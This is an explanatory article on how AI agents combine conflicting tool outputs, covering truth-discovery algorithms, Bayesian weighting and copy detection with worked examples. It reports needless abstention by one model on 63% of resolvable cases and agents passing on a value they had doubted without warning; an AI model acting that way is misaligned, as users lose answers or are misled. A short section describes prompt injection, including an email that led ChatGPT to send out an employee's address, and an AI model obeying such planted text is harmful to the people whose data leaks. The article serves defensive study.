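# How tool-using AI agents should weigh conflicting claims from sources of unknown reliability

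## Contradictory tool outputs and what an agent has to decide

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a database, and choosing its next step based on the results. These results often contradict each other. Suppose a traveller asks an agent when tonight's flight leaves, and the agent queries five sources of unknown accuracy. Two give 6:15 pm and three give 6:45 pm. The three may be right, or they may all have taken a wrong time from the same feed. The agent can report one of the times, look for better evidence, or tell the traveller that it could not determine the time.

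Public data contain many disagreements of this kind. Li, Dong and colleagues (2012), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, collected flight information from 38 websites throughout December 2011. On the day they examined most closely, the sites gave conflicting values for 39% of the items, even though the researchers ignored differences of up to about ten minutes. For flight AA119, three sites gave three different scheduled arrival times, and one, Orbitz, also had the wrong departure time. Orbitz was among the best sources, with 98% of its checkable values correct.

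### How claims reach an agent

Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically "just LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The model writes a request, such as a search query. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result, called the tool output, to the text the model is working from. The model then either makes another request or answers. The guide refers to tool results as "ground truth" from the environment. That term suits the pass-or-fail test results a programming agent gets for its code better than it suits web search results, which only show what some website published.

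A source is anything that supplies a claim to the agent, and one tool output may carry claims from several sources. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a web search returned up to five results, each with a title, an address and some text, so the agent could see whose pages it was reading. An agent that can see the address may still choose a poor source. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, report that their early research agents consistently chose content farms (sites built to rank well in search engines) over authoritative but lower-ranked academic papers and personal blogs.

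Other tools show less of a claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and through whose hands it passed. A database may return a value with no record of who entered it or when. A sub-agent is a second model that takes over part of the work and reports back. In the same experiments by Yang, Song and colleagues, the sub-agent returned a five-sentence summary of a document without the document, so the main agent had no direct way to tell whether an error came from the document or the summary.

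A code executor runs a program and returns its output. The result can be false even when the calculation is correct, if the agent used a wrong figure from an earlier search. Some agents also keep notes between sessions. A stored note is no more accurate than the page it came from, and it may be out of date by the time the agent reads it again.

### How a claim comes to be wrong

Li and colleagues examined 25 flight items by hand to find out why the sites disagreed. They attributed 56% of the inconsistency to errors, 33% to ambiguity about what a value meant and 11% to outdated data. In a parallel collection of stock prices, ambiguity explained about half of the cases and outdated data about a third. The samples are small and the web has changed since 2011, but these causes are not specific to that year.

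Honest errors include slips such as a wrong unit. One stock site gave a figure of 76 billion where most others gave 76 million. Data that were once correct can also go stale. The site StockSmart stopped refreshing its pages at the start of June 2011, and the next month only 6% of its values were correct. Some flight sites kept listing an "actual" departure time for flights the airline had already cancelled.

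Sometimes the source is right and the agent misreads it. A few flight sites listed takeoff as the departure time, while most listed when the aircraft left the gate. Both times can be accurate, and they conflict only if the agent treats them as answers to the same question. An agent can also misread evidence prepared to help it. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) had language models classify network traffic from the reports of four detectors, and gave them scores from a separate check on the raw data. The models often misread the scores. Zhang then replaced the scores with a plain statement of which traffic type the check supported, and required the model to repeat it before giving a verdict. With three of the four detectors persistently wrong, one model's accuracy rose from 55% to 100%. Zhang made the revision because of failures on the test data, so the gain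 may be overstated, but the result of the check was the same under both wordings.

A tool can also be faulty. Zhang lists detectors that are misconfigured or compromised, or that drift as conditions change. Some of these faults persist, so the tool builds up a bad record that an agent could learn from. Others are sporadic and occur in a tool with a good record.

Finally, somebody may want people to believe a false claim. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how researchers put out information about a made-up illness and chatbots then presented the illness as real. Honest mistakes often leave traces, such as an implausible unit or an old date, but a person who plants a falsehood can remove them. In one version of the detector experiment, Zhang gave each wrong output a confidence level drawn from the same detector's correct outputs,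 so that confidence didn't indicate which outputs were wrong.

### False data and injected instructions

Deliberate falsehood is easy to confuse with prompt injection, a better-known attack on agents. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as instructions that an attacker places in external content to make the model do something the user didn't request. An early version was a Wikipedia article containing commands to visiting AI agents. A 2025 attack on ChatGPT used an ordinary-looking office email about a restructuring, which contained instructions for the assistant to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside system. The attack worked in half of the tests.

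A corrupted output, by contrast, is a tool output that a fault, an attacker or an experimenter has changed so that it contains a plausible false claim but no instructions. If a page lists a flight at 6:45 when it is scheduled for 6:15, a filter that looks for commands will miss the error, because the false sentence has the same form as the true one and the filter has no access to the airline's schedule. Zhang concludes that defences aimed at instructions do not apply to wrong data. OpenAI writes that as injections come to resemble persuasion, spotting one becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the necessary context.

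Two stronger defences against injection also let most false data through. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) proposes that a model should extract from each output only the data the agent needs, in the expected format and subject to logical checks. If the agent needs a clock time, this filters out a hidden command but not a false time. The logical checks would catch some errors, such as one site's arrival time for flight AA119, which was impossible given the usual length of a coast-to-coast flight. They would not catch a departure time that is half an hour off.

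The other defence limits what a manipulated agent can do. For example, ChatGPT may show the user any information it is about to send to a third party and ask for confirmation. This helps against data theft, but not against a false departure time, which harms the traveller through the answer they asked for.

### Conflicts between sources and conflicts with memory

A language model also has knowledge from training, stored in its parameters. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of knowledge conflict. A source can contradict what the model learned (a source-memory conflict), sources can contradict each other (a source-source conflict), or the model's own knowledge can be inconsistent, so that its answer changes with the wording of a question.

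In a source-memory conflict, the agent already has a candidate answer, but how reliable that answer is depends on the question. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies updated information as a common cause of these conflicts. The source is right in such cases because the world changed after the model was trained. In other cases, the model's memory is right and the source is wrong. All 14 models that Yang, Song and colleagues tested could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results. A fixed rule of always preferring sources or always preferring memory would fail in one of these cases.

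When sources conflict with each other, what a model learned in training is often no help. No model learned tonight's departure time, for example. Zhang points out that the agent in the detector study likewise has essentially no prior opinion about an individual network connection, so its verdict depends entirely on how it reconciles the tools' outputs.

Sources can contradict each other without any of them being false. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,781 cases in which the texts given to a model conflict, and sorted them into six types. Three types have a correct answer: misinformation, claims that were true at different times, and lines of reasoning where one contains a flawed step. In the other three, the texts differ in their level of detail, express different perspectives, or concern different things that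 share a name. In those cases, a model should report what each text contributes and explain how they relate. The best of seven models chose correctly in 68% of the temporal cases, 62% of the misinformation cases and 44% of the reasoning cases. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

### Priors, likelihood ratios and independence

Bayes' rule is the standard procedure in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence. For example, an agent might want to know whether a shop opens on Sundays, in a town where 20% of shops do. That 20% is the prior, the probability before the agent consults any source. As odds, the chance that the shop opens against the chance that it doesn't, the prior is 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

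An online directory lists the shop as open. In the past, the directory has listed as open 90% of the shops that open on Sundays and 15% of those that do not. Dividing 90% by 15% gives a likelihood ratio of 6, so the listing is six times as probable if the shop opens as if it stays closed. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives odds of 6 to 4, which is a posterior probability (the probability after the evidence) of 60%.

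Of every 100 shops, the directory lists 86 correctly (18 of the 20 that open and 68 of the 80 that stay closed). But 12 of the 30 shops it lists as open are closed. So a source that is right 86% of the time overall can be right only 60% of the time when it makes the less common claim.

A second directory with the same error rates also lists the shop as open. If the two directories err separately, the agent multiplies the odds by 6 again, which brings them to 36 to 4, a probability of 90%. The multiplication requires conditional independence, which means that, given the truth about the shop, the first listing doesn't help predict the second. The condition allows two accurate directories to agree often because both are usually right, but it rules out any further link between their errors. If the second directory copied the first, its listing adds nothing and the probability stays at 60%.

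If the second directory had independently listed the shop as closed, the probability would have fallen to 15%. That is below the prior because a "closed" listing from these directories is slightly stronger evidence than an "open" one, so one of each does not cancel out.

### Estimating, combining and choosing

The directory example assumed known error rates. An agent on the open web seldom has them, so it must first estimate how reliable each source is. Reliability is the probability that a source's claim on a given kind of question is true. A single score for a whole site would not show how its reliability varies between kinds of question. FlightAware had the right departure time for flight AA119, but Li and colleagues found that it often gave wrong scheduled arrival times.

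The second task is to combine the claims, giving more weight to reliable sources and allowing for dependence between them. Sources are dependent when a connection, such as copying or a shared base model, makes them err together. In the flight data, copying had made some wrong values the most common. Language models do not necessarily weigh claims by reliability or dependence. Yang, Liu and colleagues found a consistent bias towards whichever text came first. When one small model summarised texts about different things with the same name, the first text accounted for 69% of the measured influence on its answer.

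The third task is to choose between answering, checking and abstaining. Checking means finding evidence about the claim that the conflicting sources cannot influence. Abstaining means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. The choice depends on both the stakes and the probabilities. A traveller who plans for a 6:15 flight loses half an hour if it leaves at 6:45, while the reverse mistake means missing the flight. The agent might therefore reasonably advise planning for 6:15 even if it thinks 6:45 is more likely. An agent that rejects a claim must rely on whatever other information it has. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, found that rejecting bad evidence improved results only when the agent's fallback answer was reliable.

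An agent can manage the first task and still fail at the third. In some of the reasoning records that Yang, Song and colleagues examined, the agent questioned a tool output and stated the correct value, then gave the user the false one without a warning. This is credulity, which means adopting a claim despite having grounds to doubt it. The opposite failure is needless abstention, which means declining to answer when the evidence supports an answer well enough to act on. Zhang ran the detectors without any corruption and picked out 300 cases in which they disagreed. A vote weighted by each detector's known reliability was right at least 99% of the time, but one of the language models abstained on 63% of the cases.

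An agent can trust sources too much or too little, and reducing one failure can increase the other. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes audits by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news. In 2024 most chatbots declined many questions about news and politics. A year later they answered every prompt, and the share of responses with false information had risen from 18% to 35%. The chatbots had also gained web search, so their greater willingness to answer may not explain the whole rise. The figure was still above 28% in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which covered January of that year, although chatbots did better than expected on foreign propaganda in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). A low rate of false answers is a good sign only if the chatbot still answers the questions it can get right. The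 aim is calibrated distrust, which means doubting a source in proportion to the evidence and the stakes.

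## Estimating source reliability and truth together

An agent that doesn't know the correct answers can still estimate how reliable its sources are by comparing their claims across many questions. If one directory's opening hours usually match those in other directories, it is probably accurate, because independent sources are more likely to agree on the truth than on the same mistake.

Truth discovery uses this pattern to estimate which claims are true and how reliable each source is, both at once. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe the principle as circular. A source that often gives true information receives a high reliability, and a claim with reliable sources behind it has a better chance of being selected as true. Since neither can come first, most methods start from a guess and improve the two estimates in turn:

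1. Give every source the same starting reliability, often 0.8.
2. For each question, compute a belief (a probability) for each answer from the reliabilities of the sources that gave it and of those that gave another.
3. Reset each source's reliability to the average belief in the claims it made.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reliabilities barely change.

With equal reliabilities, step 2 picks the same winner as a majority vote. Once the reliabilities differ, a claim with fewer sources can win. The survey illustrates this with three sources that give birthplaces for six politicians. Sources 1 and 3 give Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace and only Source 2 gives Hawaii, yet the survey lists Hawaii as the result of truth discovery.

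The answers in the example don't support that result, though. Sources 2 and 3 agree with each other on three politicians, each agrees with Source 1 on one, and all three differ on the last. Sources 2 and 3 have equivalent records, so a loop that starts from equal reliabilities will keep rating them equally. Kenya stays ahead because Source 1 also gives that answer. To reach Hawaii, the loop would need more questions on which Source 2 did better, or prior knowledge about the sources.

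### The Dawid–Skene model and log-odds weights

The best-known statistical version of this loop is the Dawid–Skene model. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Researchers now use it mostly for crowdsourcing, where many paid workers label the same items. In its full form, each source has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each possible report for each possible true answer.

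The one-parameter version, also known as the one-coin model, replaces the table with a single accuracy A. *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification* (2019) spells out what this assumes: a source's accuracy stays the same over time and across questions, and sources err independently given the truth. On a yes/no question, the source is right with probability A and wrong with probability 1 − A. For any proposed set of true answers, let r be the number of a source's answers that match the set and w the number that do not. The probability of everything the sources answered is then a product over all sources:

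P(all answers | proposed truth) = ∏ Aʳ × (1 − A)ʷ

Dawid and Skene looked for the error rates that make the observed answers most probable. They used expectation–maximisation, a general algorithm for problems with hidden quantities. Here it alternates between computing beliefs about the true answers and re-estimating the error rates from those beliefs. These are steps 2 and 3 of the loop in the one-parameter version.

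The belief in step 2 follows from Bayes' rule. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, each source that answers "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by A/(1 − A), and each source that answers "no" divides them by its own ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote, in which a source of accuracy A has the weight

ln(A/(1 − A))

A source's weight is 0 at an accuracy of 0.5, 0.41 at 0.6, 1.39 at 0.8 and 2.94 at 0.95. So one source that is right 95% of the time outweighs seven independent sources that are each right 60% of the time. A source that is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

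Many questions have more than two possible answers. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, assume that each question has one true value and n false ones, and that a source in error is equally likely to give any of the false ones. It then gives a particular false value with probability (1 − A)/n, and its weight becomes

ln(nA/(1 − A))

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when a question has several possible false answers, because two sources that are both wrong will usually give different answers. If there are n false answers, a source's claim counts as evidence for that answer whenever the source's accuracy exceeds 1/(n + 1). With five false answers, that threshold is about 17%, so a source that is wrong most of the time can still be useful.

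Dong and colleagues apply this to three sources that name three different employers for the same researcher, so a vote would be tied. If the sources' accuracies are 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4, and there are five possible false values, the formula gives the first source's answer a probability of about 0.92.

### Three sources and five questions

This example shows what the loop does with very little data. Three sources answer five yes/no questions. S1 and S2 always agree with each other, and S3 disagrees with them on two questions.

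Every source starts with an accuracy of 0.8, which means odds of 4 to 1. On the three unanimous questions, the odds for the shared answer are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a belief of 0.985. On the two disputed questions, S3's answer cancels one of the other two, so the odds for the majority answer are 4 to 1, a belief of 0.80.

Step 3 then averages the beliefs in each source's claims. S1 and S2 each made three claims with a belief of 0.985 and two with a belief of 0.80, so their estimated accuracy rises to 0.91. S3 made the same three unanimous claims and two with a belief of 0.20, so its estimated accuracy falls to 0.67. With these new estimates, the odds for the majority answer on a disputed question are about 51 to 1.

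| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of S1 and S2 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy of S3 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Belief in the majority answer on a disputed question | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.9998 |

Belief in the majority answer rises from 0.80 to 0.98 in one round with no new evidence. Some increase is reasonable, because five agreements out of five suggest that S1 and S2 are accurate, if they err independently. But the loop treats each estimated accuracy as exact, and five questions are too few to justify that. A source with a true accuracy of 0.8 would get three or fewer out of five right about a quarter of the time, so S3's low score may just be chance.

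An agent can allow for this by averaging over each source's possible accuracies. If it considers a range of accuracies with a mean of 0.8 (a Beta distribution with parameters 4 and 1), its belief in the majority answer is about 0.92. Any rise above that, to 0.98 and beyond, is overconfidence. If S2 had copied S1, each dispute would be one source against another, and the belief should be 0.50.

### How TruthFinder, ACCU and the Latent Truth Model differ

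Database researchers developed their own versions of the loop for web data. Three well-known ones differ in how they treat competing claims and in what they count as an error.

TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues published in 2008, scores a claim by the probability that at least one of its sources is right. If every source has a reliability of 0.8, a claim with two sources scores 1 − 0.2², or 0.96, and a claim with three sources scores 0.992. For the flight with two sources for 6:15 and three for 6:45, both times would look almost certain, although at most one can be correct. TruthFinder then adjusts the scores so that similar values raise each other's scores and agreement between possibly dependent sources counts for less. It picks the highest-scoring value, so inflated scores do not always lead to a wrong choice, but they make its probabilities a poor guide to when an agent should check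 or abstain. On the stock data that Li and colleagues collected, TruthFinder estimated an average source accuracy of 0.97, which was 14% too high.

ACCU, the method of Dong and colleagues, requires the probabilities of the possible values to add up to 1, so each source that supports one time lowers the probability of the other. With only two possible times and accuracies of 0.8, the three sources for 6:45 give it a probability of 0.80. The full method also looks for copying between sources, but a simpler version treats them all as independent. Dong and colleagues tested the simpler version on author lists from 877 online bookstores and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A plain vote found the correct list for 71% of these books, and the simpler version of ACCU found it for 79%. However, ACCU overestimated the stores' average accuracy, at 0.62 instead of the true 0.54.

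The Latent Truth Model allows a question to have more than one true value. Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration*, designed it for attributes such as the cast of a film. The model treats each name as a separate claim that may be true or false, and it gives each source two reliability figures. Sensitivity is the share of true names the source lists, and specificity is the share of false names it leaves out.

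In an example from Zhao and colleagues, Netflix lists only one of three actors in a Harry Potter film. A made-up site, BadSource.com, lists two of them and adds Johnny Depp, who was not in it. Each source is right about two of the four names, so a method that gives each source a single accuracy score would trust them equally. Scoring omissions and false additions separately shows the difference. Netflix omits actors but does not add false ones, so a name on its list is good evidence that the actor was in the film, and a missing name is weak evidence that the actor was not.

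The model starts by labelling every claim true or false at random. It then redraws each label many times, based on the sources' records on all the other claims, and uses the share of "true" draws to estimate the probability that the claim is true. This averages over each source's possible reliabilities instead of fixing one value. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the model classified 99.5% of book-author claims correctly, against 88% for voting. On a harder set of films with conflicting director credits, it scored 89% against 82%. TruthFinder accepted every claim in both sets, which shows that its scoring is poorly suited to questions with several true answers.

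### What the estimates depend on

Agreement rates alone can reveal sources' accuracy, but only under certain conditions. If two sources with accuracies A and B err independently on yes/no questions, the share of questions on which they agree, minus the share on which they disagree, should equal (2A − 1)(2B − 1). This is one equation with two unknowns, so two sources are not enough. Three sources form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns.

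In the example above, the difference is 1 for the pair S1 and S2, and 0.2 for S3 paired with either of them. Solving the equations gives (2A − 1)² = 0.04 for S3, so its accuracy is either 0.6 or 0.4. The loop's estimate was approaching 0.6. The same equations give S1 and S2 an accuracy of either 1 or 0.

Swapping "yes" and "no" throughout the estimated truth and replacing every accuracy A with 1 − A turns one solution into the other without changing the probability of the observed answers. S1 and S2 are always right in one solution and always wrong in the other. More questions would not help to choose between the solutions, because both would fit the answers equally well.

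Choosing between a solution and its mirror image requires an outside assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) lists the usual ones: every source has an accuracy of at least 0.5, the average accuracy is at least 0.5, or one particular source has an accuracy of at least 0.5. The last is the most useful to an agent, since if it knows that a single source is better than chance, it can judge all the others against that source. In the worked example, the starting value of 0.8 determined which solution the loop reached, and a starting value of 0.2 would have led it to the mirror image.

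The Latent Truth Model has the same problem. Zhao and colleagues gave it a strong prior that sources rarely make false claims, with an expected specificity of about 99%. Without such a prior, they write, the model "could flip every truth while still achieving high likelihood". In tests on artificial data, its accuracy stayed close to 100% until source quality fell below about 0.6, and it was near 50% once specificity had dropped to about 0.3.

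When most sources are wrong in the same way, the loop therefore gives high reliability to the wrong sources and low reliability to the right ones. Its output looks as orderly and confident as a correct one. In *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014) created artificial datasets in which 80% of sources were always wrong and 20% were always right. When each question had only a few competing values, most of the algorithms they tested had a precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) of 0.1 to 0.4, which is worse than guessing. Precision improved as the number of competing values grew, as would be expected if the false claims were spread across more values.

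A majority of useless sources is less of a problem than a majority of misleading ones. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) analyses a crowd made up mostly of spammers, who answer at random. Majority voting does not converge on the truth in such a crowd, but the error of the Dawid–Skene method shrinks exponentially. Random answers do not agree consistently with anything, so the method gives them almost no weight. The paper also found that majority voting is more robust than Dawid–Skene when the Dawid–Skene model's assumptions are false.

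Independence between sources is the assumption most likely to be false. When two sources share an error, through copying or a common base model, the loop counts it as two separate confirmations and raises the estimated reliability of both.

The sources must also have answered many of the same questions. Even with an answer key, an accuracy of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.18 when measured on five questions and 0.04 when measured on 100. Web sources often have far fewer questions in common. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores in the data used by Dong and colleagues, fewer than 1% had at least ten books in common. An agent that reads five pages to answer one question has almost no data for estimating their reliability, unless it can use weights that a retrieval system has built up over many earlier queries.

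Finally, the loop can stop at a poor solution. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) note in *Spectral Methods meet EM* that expectation–maximisation can reach different final estimates from different starting values. To address this, they split the sources into three groups, estimate rough error rates from how the groups' answers vary together, and start the usual loop from those rates. They prove that this gives close to the best achievable accuracy, provided that each group on average gives the correct label more often than any particular wrong one.

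### Whether any algorithm wins

Li and colleagues compared voting with 15 other methods on their stock and flight data, and no method was best on both. The most accurate method on the stock data used a separate reliability for each attribute, such as price or volume. It was right on 93.0% of items, compared with 90.8% for voting. The most accurate method on the flight data discounted copied claims and was right on 94.3% of items, compared with 86.4% for voting. Each of these two methods did worse than voting on the other dataset.

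TruthFinder beat voting slightly on stocks but got only 79.3% of the flight items right. When the methods used the sources' measured accuracies instead of estimating them, TruthFinder's score on flights rose to 95.7%, and every method beat voting. So the rules for combining claims worked well, and the failures came from the estimated reliabilities. Groups of sources that copied from each other had dominated the first rounds, and the methods had rated them as accurate.

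More sources did not always help. Li and colleagues added sources one at a time, starting with those that supplied the most correct values. Most methods did best with the first five stock sources or the first nine flight sources and got worse as more were added. An agent may gain more from choosing a few good sources than from weighting a long list.

Waguih and Berti-Équille rewrote 12 algorithms in a common framework and ran them on five real data sets. A different method had the highest precision on each.

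| Data set | Majority vote | Best method | Its precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | 0.980 | A maximum-likelihood method | 1.000 |
| Flights | 0.821 | ACCU with copy detection | 0.911 |
| Weather | 0.631 | TruthFinder | 0.644 |
| City populations | 0.821 | ACCU without copy detection | 0.854 |
| Biographies | 0.707 | 2-Estimates, which also counts votes against a value | 0.709 |

The algorithms beat majority voting by about three percentage points on average, but that figure overstates their advantage because it uses the best method for each dataset, chosen after the results were known. The perfect score for books also means little, because the method needed reformatted data and did not correctly reject a single false claim. Some methods couldn't process the biographies, which came from more than 770,000 sources.

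The Latent Truth Model did worse in the retest than in its designers' own tests. It had the lowest precision of all the methods on the book data, at 0.855, and its results varied so much that Waguih and Berti-Équille averaged 100 runs. They had also given it much weaker priors than Zhao and colleagues did, which may explain part of the difference. More generally, Waguih and Berti-Équille found that the best settings for one data set were not the best for others. This is a practical problem for an agent, which has no answer key to tune them against.

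### Language models as the judge

A language model could choose between the conflicting values directly, without the loop. Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* on three public data sets: book authors from 894 sellers, film directors from 15 websites, and the flight data that Li and colleagues collected. They listed each source's claims in a prompt and asked the model for the correct value or values. They compared the model with majority voting, a vote weighted by estimated reliability, the Latent Truth Model, and DART, which estimates a source's reliability separately for each subject area.

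They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall (the share of correct values that a method finds) into one number between 0 and 1. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model, with 16 variants of the prompt. They tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet only with the variant that worked best for GPT-4o-mini on each data set.

| Data set | Best of the four older methods | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
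|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.696 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.798 |
| Films | 0.796 | 0.817 | 0.739 | 0.804 |
| Flights | 0.821 | 0.912 | 0.812 | 0.336 |

GPT-4o-mini beat the older methods on all three datasets, but the advantage depended on the prompt and the model. When the prompt referred to "entities" and "values" instead of books and authors, GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.38 and 0.53 on books, well below the Latent Truth Model. GPT-4o scored below the best older method on films and flights. Claude Sonnet found only 22% of the correct flight values, although 77% of the values it gave were right. An output format problem could explain this gap as easily as poor judgement. These models are well behind the strongest ones now available, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

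To test whether the model had memorized the answers in training, Kucuk and colleagues replaced flight identifiers such as AA-1007-MIA-PHX with neutral labels such as FLIGHT-001. The best score fell only from 0.912 to 0.905, which suggests that memorized timetables contributed little. They did not run the same check on books and films, where memorization is more likely.

The older methods may also have been at a disadvantage. They ran with default settings, and none of the four detects copying, which had mattered most on the flight data. They also compare values as strings of characters, so they can treat two notations for the same time as a conflict, whereas a language model can recognise them as equal. Zhao and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.997 for the Latent Truth Model on a carefully cleaned collection of book authors from the same marketplace, compared with 0.696 here. Part of the language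 model's lead may therefore come from handling formats better, and ordinary data cleaning could also fix format differences.

The experiment did not test whether a language model can estimate reliability, because each prompt covered a single book, film or flight. The model saw the sources' names but not how often each had been right about other items. Kucuk and colleagues conclude that the model relied mainly on how consistent the claims were with one another. An agent could combine the two approaches by using a language model to decide which claims mean the same thing and a statistical method to track each source's record across questions.

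## Detecting copied sources

The truth-discovery loop counts copied mistakes as separate confirmations unless it detects the copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions two false stories that spread from source to source: a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines.

Websites often don't say where their data come from, so an agent usually has to infer copying from the data. Agreement alone is weak evidence of copying, because two accurate, independent sources also agree most of the time. A shared mistake is much stronger evidence, because independent sources seldom make the same error. For example, if two directories list the same correct phone number for a shop, each may have checked it, but if they list the same wrong number, one probably copied the other, or both copied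 a third.

### The shared-error test

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava turned this idea into a Bayesian test in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). The test sorts all the questions that two sources have both answered by whether the sources give the same true value, the same false value, or different values. It then calculates how much more probable each outcome is if one source copies from the other than if they work independently.

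The calculation uses three numbers. A is the probability that a value is true when a source supplies it independently. As in ACCU, n is the number of possible false values, all equally likely. The copying rate, c, is the probability that a copier takes any given value from the original.

Two independent sources both give the true value with probability A². They give the same false value with probability (1 − A)²/n. If one source copies, then with probability c the two values match automatically, and the shared value is true with probability A. With probability 1 − c, the copier supplies its own value and the independent case applies. Dividing the probability under copying by the probability under independence gives the factor by which each outcome multiplies the odds of copying:

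- Same true value: c/A + (1 − c)
- Same false value: cn/(1 − A) + (1 − c)
- Different values: 1 − c

For an accuracy of 0.65, ten false values and a copying rate of 0.8, the results are:

| Outcome on one question | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Odds of copying multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | 0.42 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Same false value | 0.012 | 0.28 | 23 |
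| Different values | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.2 |

Suppose two sites answer ten of the same questions and agree on seven. The agent starts with a 20% probability that one copies the other, the value Dong and colleagues used in their experiments. If all seven shared answers are true, the probability of copying falls to about 2%. If two of the seven are false, it rises to 86%.

The test requires knowing which values are false, but the agent is still trying to find that out. Dong and colleagues therefore made copy detection part of the loop, so that each round uses the previous round's estimates of which values are true.

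In a later overview, Dong and colleagues stress that copy detection has to start in the first round. Otherwise, a source with many copiers can win the first vote, which makes its errors look like true values. In the example above, each shared error would then multiply the odds of copying by 1.4 instead of 23. To avoid this, the first round allows for the possibility that a shared value is true or false.

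Their main example has five sources that name the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five. The fourth and fifth copied from the third, and the fifth added an error. Because of the copying, a majority vote gets three employers wrong. In the first round, the test gives a 0.87 probability of copying between the first two sources, which agree on three researchers, and 0.99 for each pair among the other three. Discounting the suspected copies selects the right employer for four researchers. The first two sources' shared values now look true, so the probability of copying between them falls to 0.18, while the other three pairs stay at 0.97 or more. The method gets the fifth researcher's employer right only when it also weights sources by accuracy.

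### Removing copied votes from a flight time

Suppose five sources list a flight's departure time. Two of them, with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, list 14:10. The other three, each with an accuracy of 0.65, list 15:40. There are ten possible false times.

If the sources are independent, each one multiplies the score of the time it gives by nA/(1 − A). That factor is 90 for the first source, 40 for the second and about 18.6 for each of the other three. The score for 14:10 is 90 × 40, or 3,600, and the score for 15:40 is 18.6 cubed, or about 6,400. The nine times that nobody reported score 1 each. Dividing the score for 15:40 by the total of all the scores gives a probability of 0.64.

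Suppose two of the three sources for 15:40 copied the third. If the agent counts all three as one source, the score for 15:40 drops from 6,400 to 18.6, and 14:10 becomes the more likely answer, with a probability of 0.992.

Copiers may also check some values or add their own, so ignoring them completely would waste evidence. ACCU with copy detection instead gives each source a fractional vote. It takes the sources for a value one at a time and multiplies each new source's vote by 1 − cP for every earlier source, where P is the probability that the two are dependent. It then multiplies the source's log-odds weight by the resulting fraction.

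If copying is certain among the three sources for 15:40 and the copying rate is 0.8, their votes count as 1, 0.2 and 0.04, for a total of 1.24, and the probability of 14:10 is 0.987. If each pair has only a 40% probability of dependence, the votes count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46, for a total of 2.14, and the probability of 14:10 falls to 0.87.

Copying can change the answer even if the agent can't prove it happened. In this example, 15:40 stays ahead only if its three sources count for more than 2.8 votes. If the two sources for 14:10 are independent of each other, a 9% probability of dependence between each pair of those three sources is enough to bring them below 2.8.

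The fractional votes are an approximation, because an exact count would have to consider every possible pattern of copying, and the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of sources. For three sources with a 40% probability of dependence between each pair, the exact total is 2.08 votes and the approximation is 2.14. Dong and colleagues proved that the approximation is never below the exact total and never more than 50% above it.

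### Who copied whom

The factors in the table are the same whichever source did the copying. To work out which one copied, Dong and colleagues compare the accuracy of the shared values with each source's overall accuracy. If two sites share values that are mostly wrong, and one site is otherwise accurate, that site is probably the copier. Identifying the copier matters because it should lose most of its vote, while the original should keep its full vote.

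Accuracy was a poor guide to the direction of copying. *Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources* (Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues, 2010) tested the 2009 method on artificial chains in which each source copied from the one before. The method detected all the direct copying but got the direction right only 18% of the time.

Their new method also uses the format and completeness of the data. A bookshop that lists one author as "Loshin, Peter" and another as "Jonathan Lazar" may have copied from two shops with different styles. It also accounts for copiers that take whole records. If two sites agree on every detail of three books and on almost nothing about two others, copying is more likely than if the same number of matches were scattered across all five.

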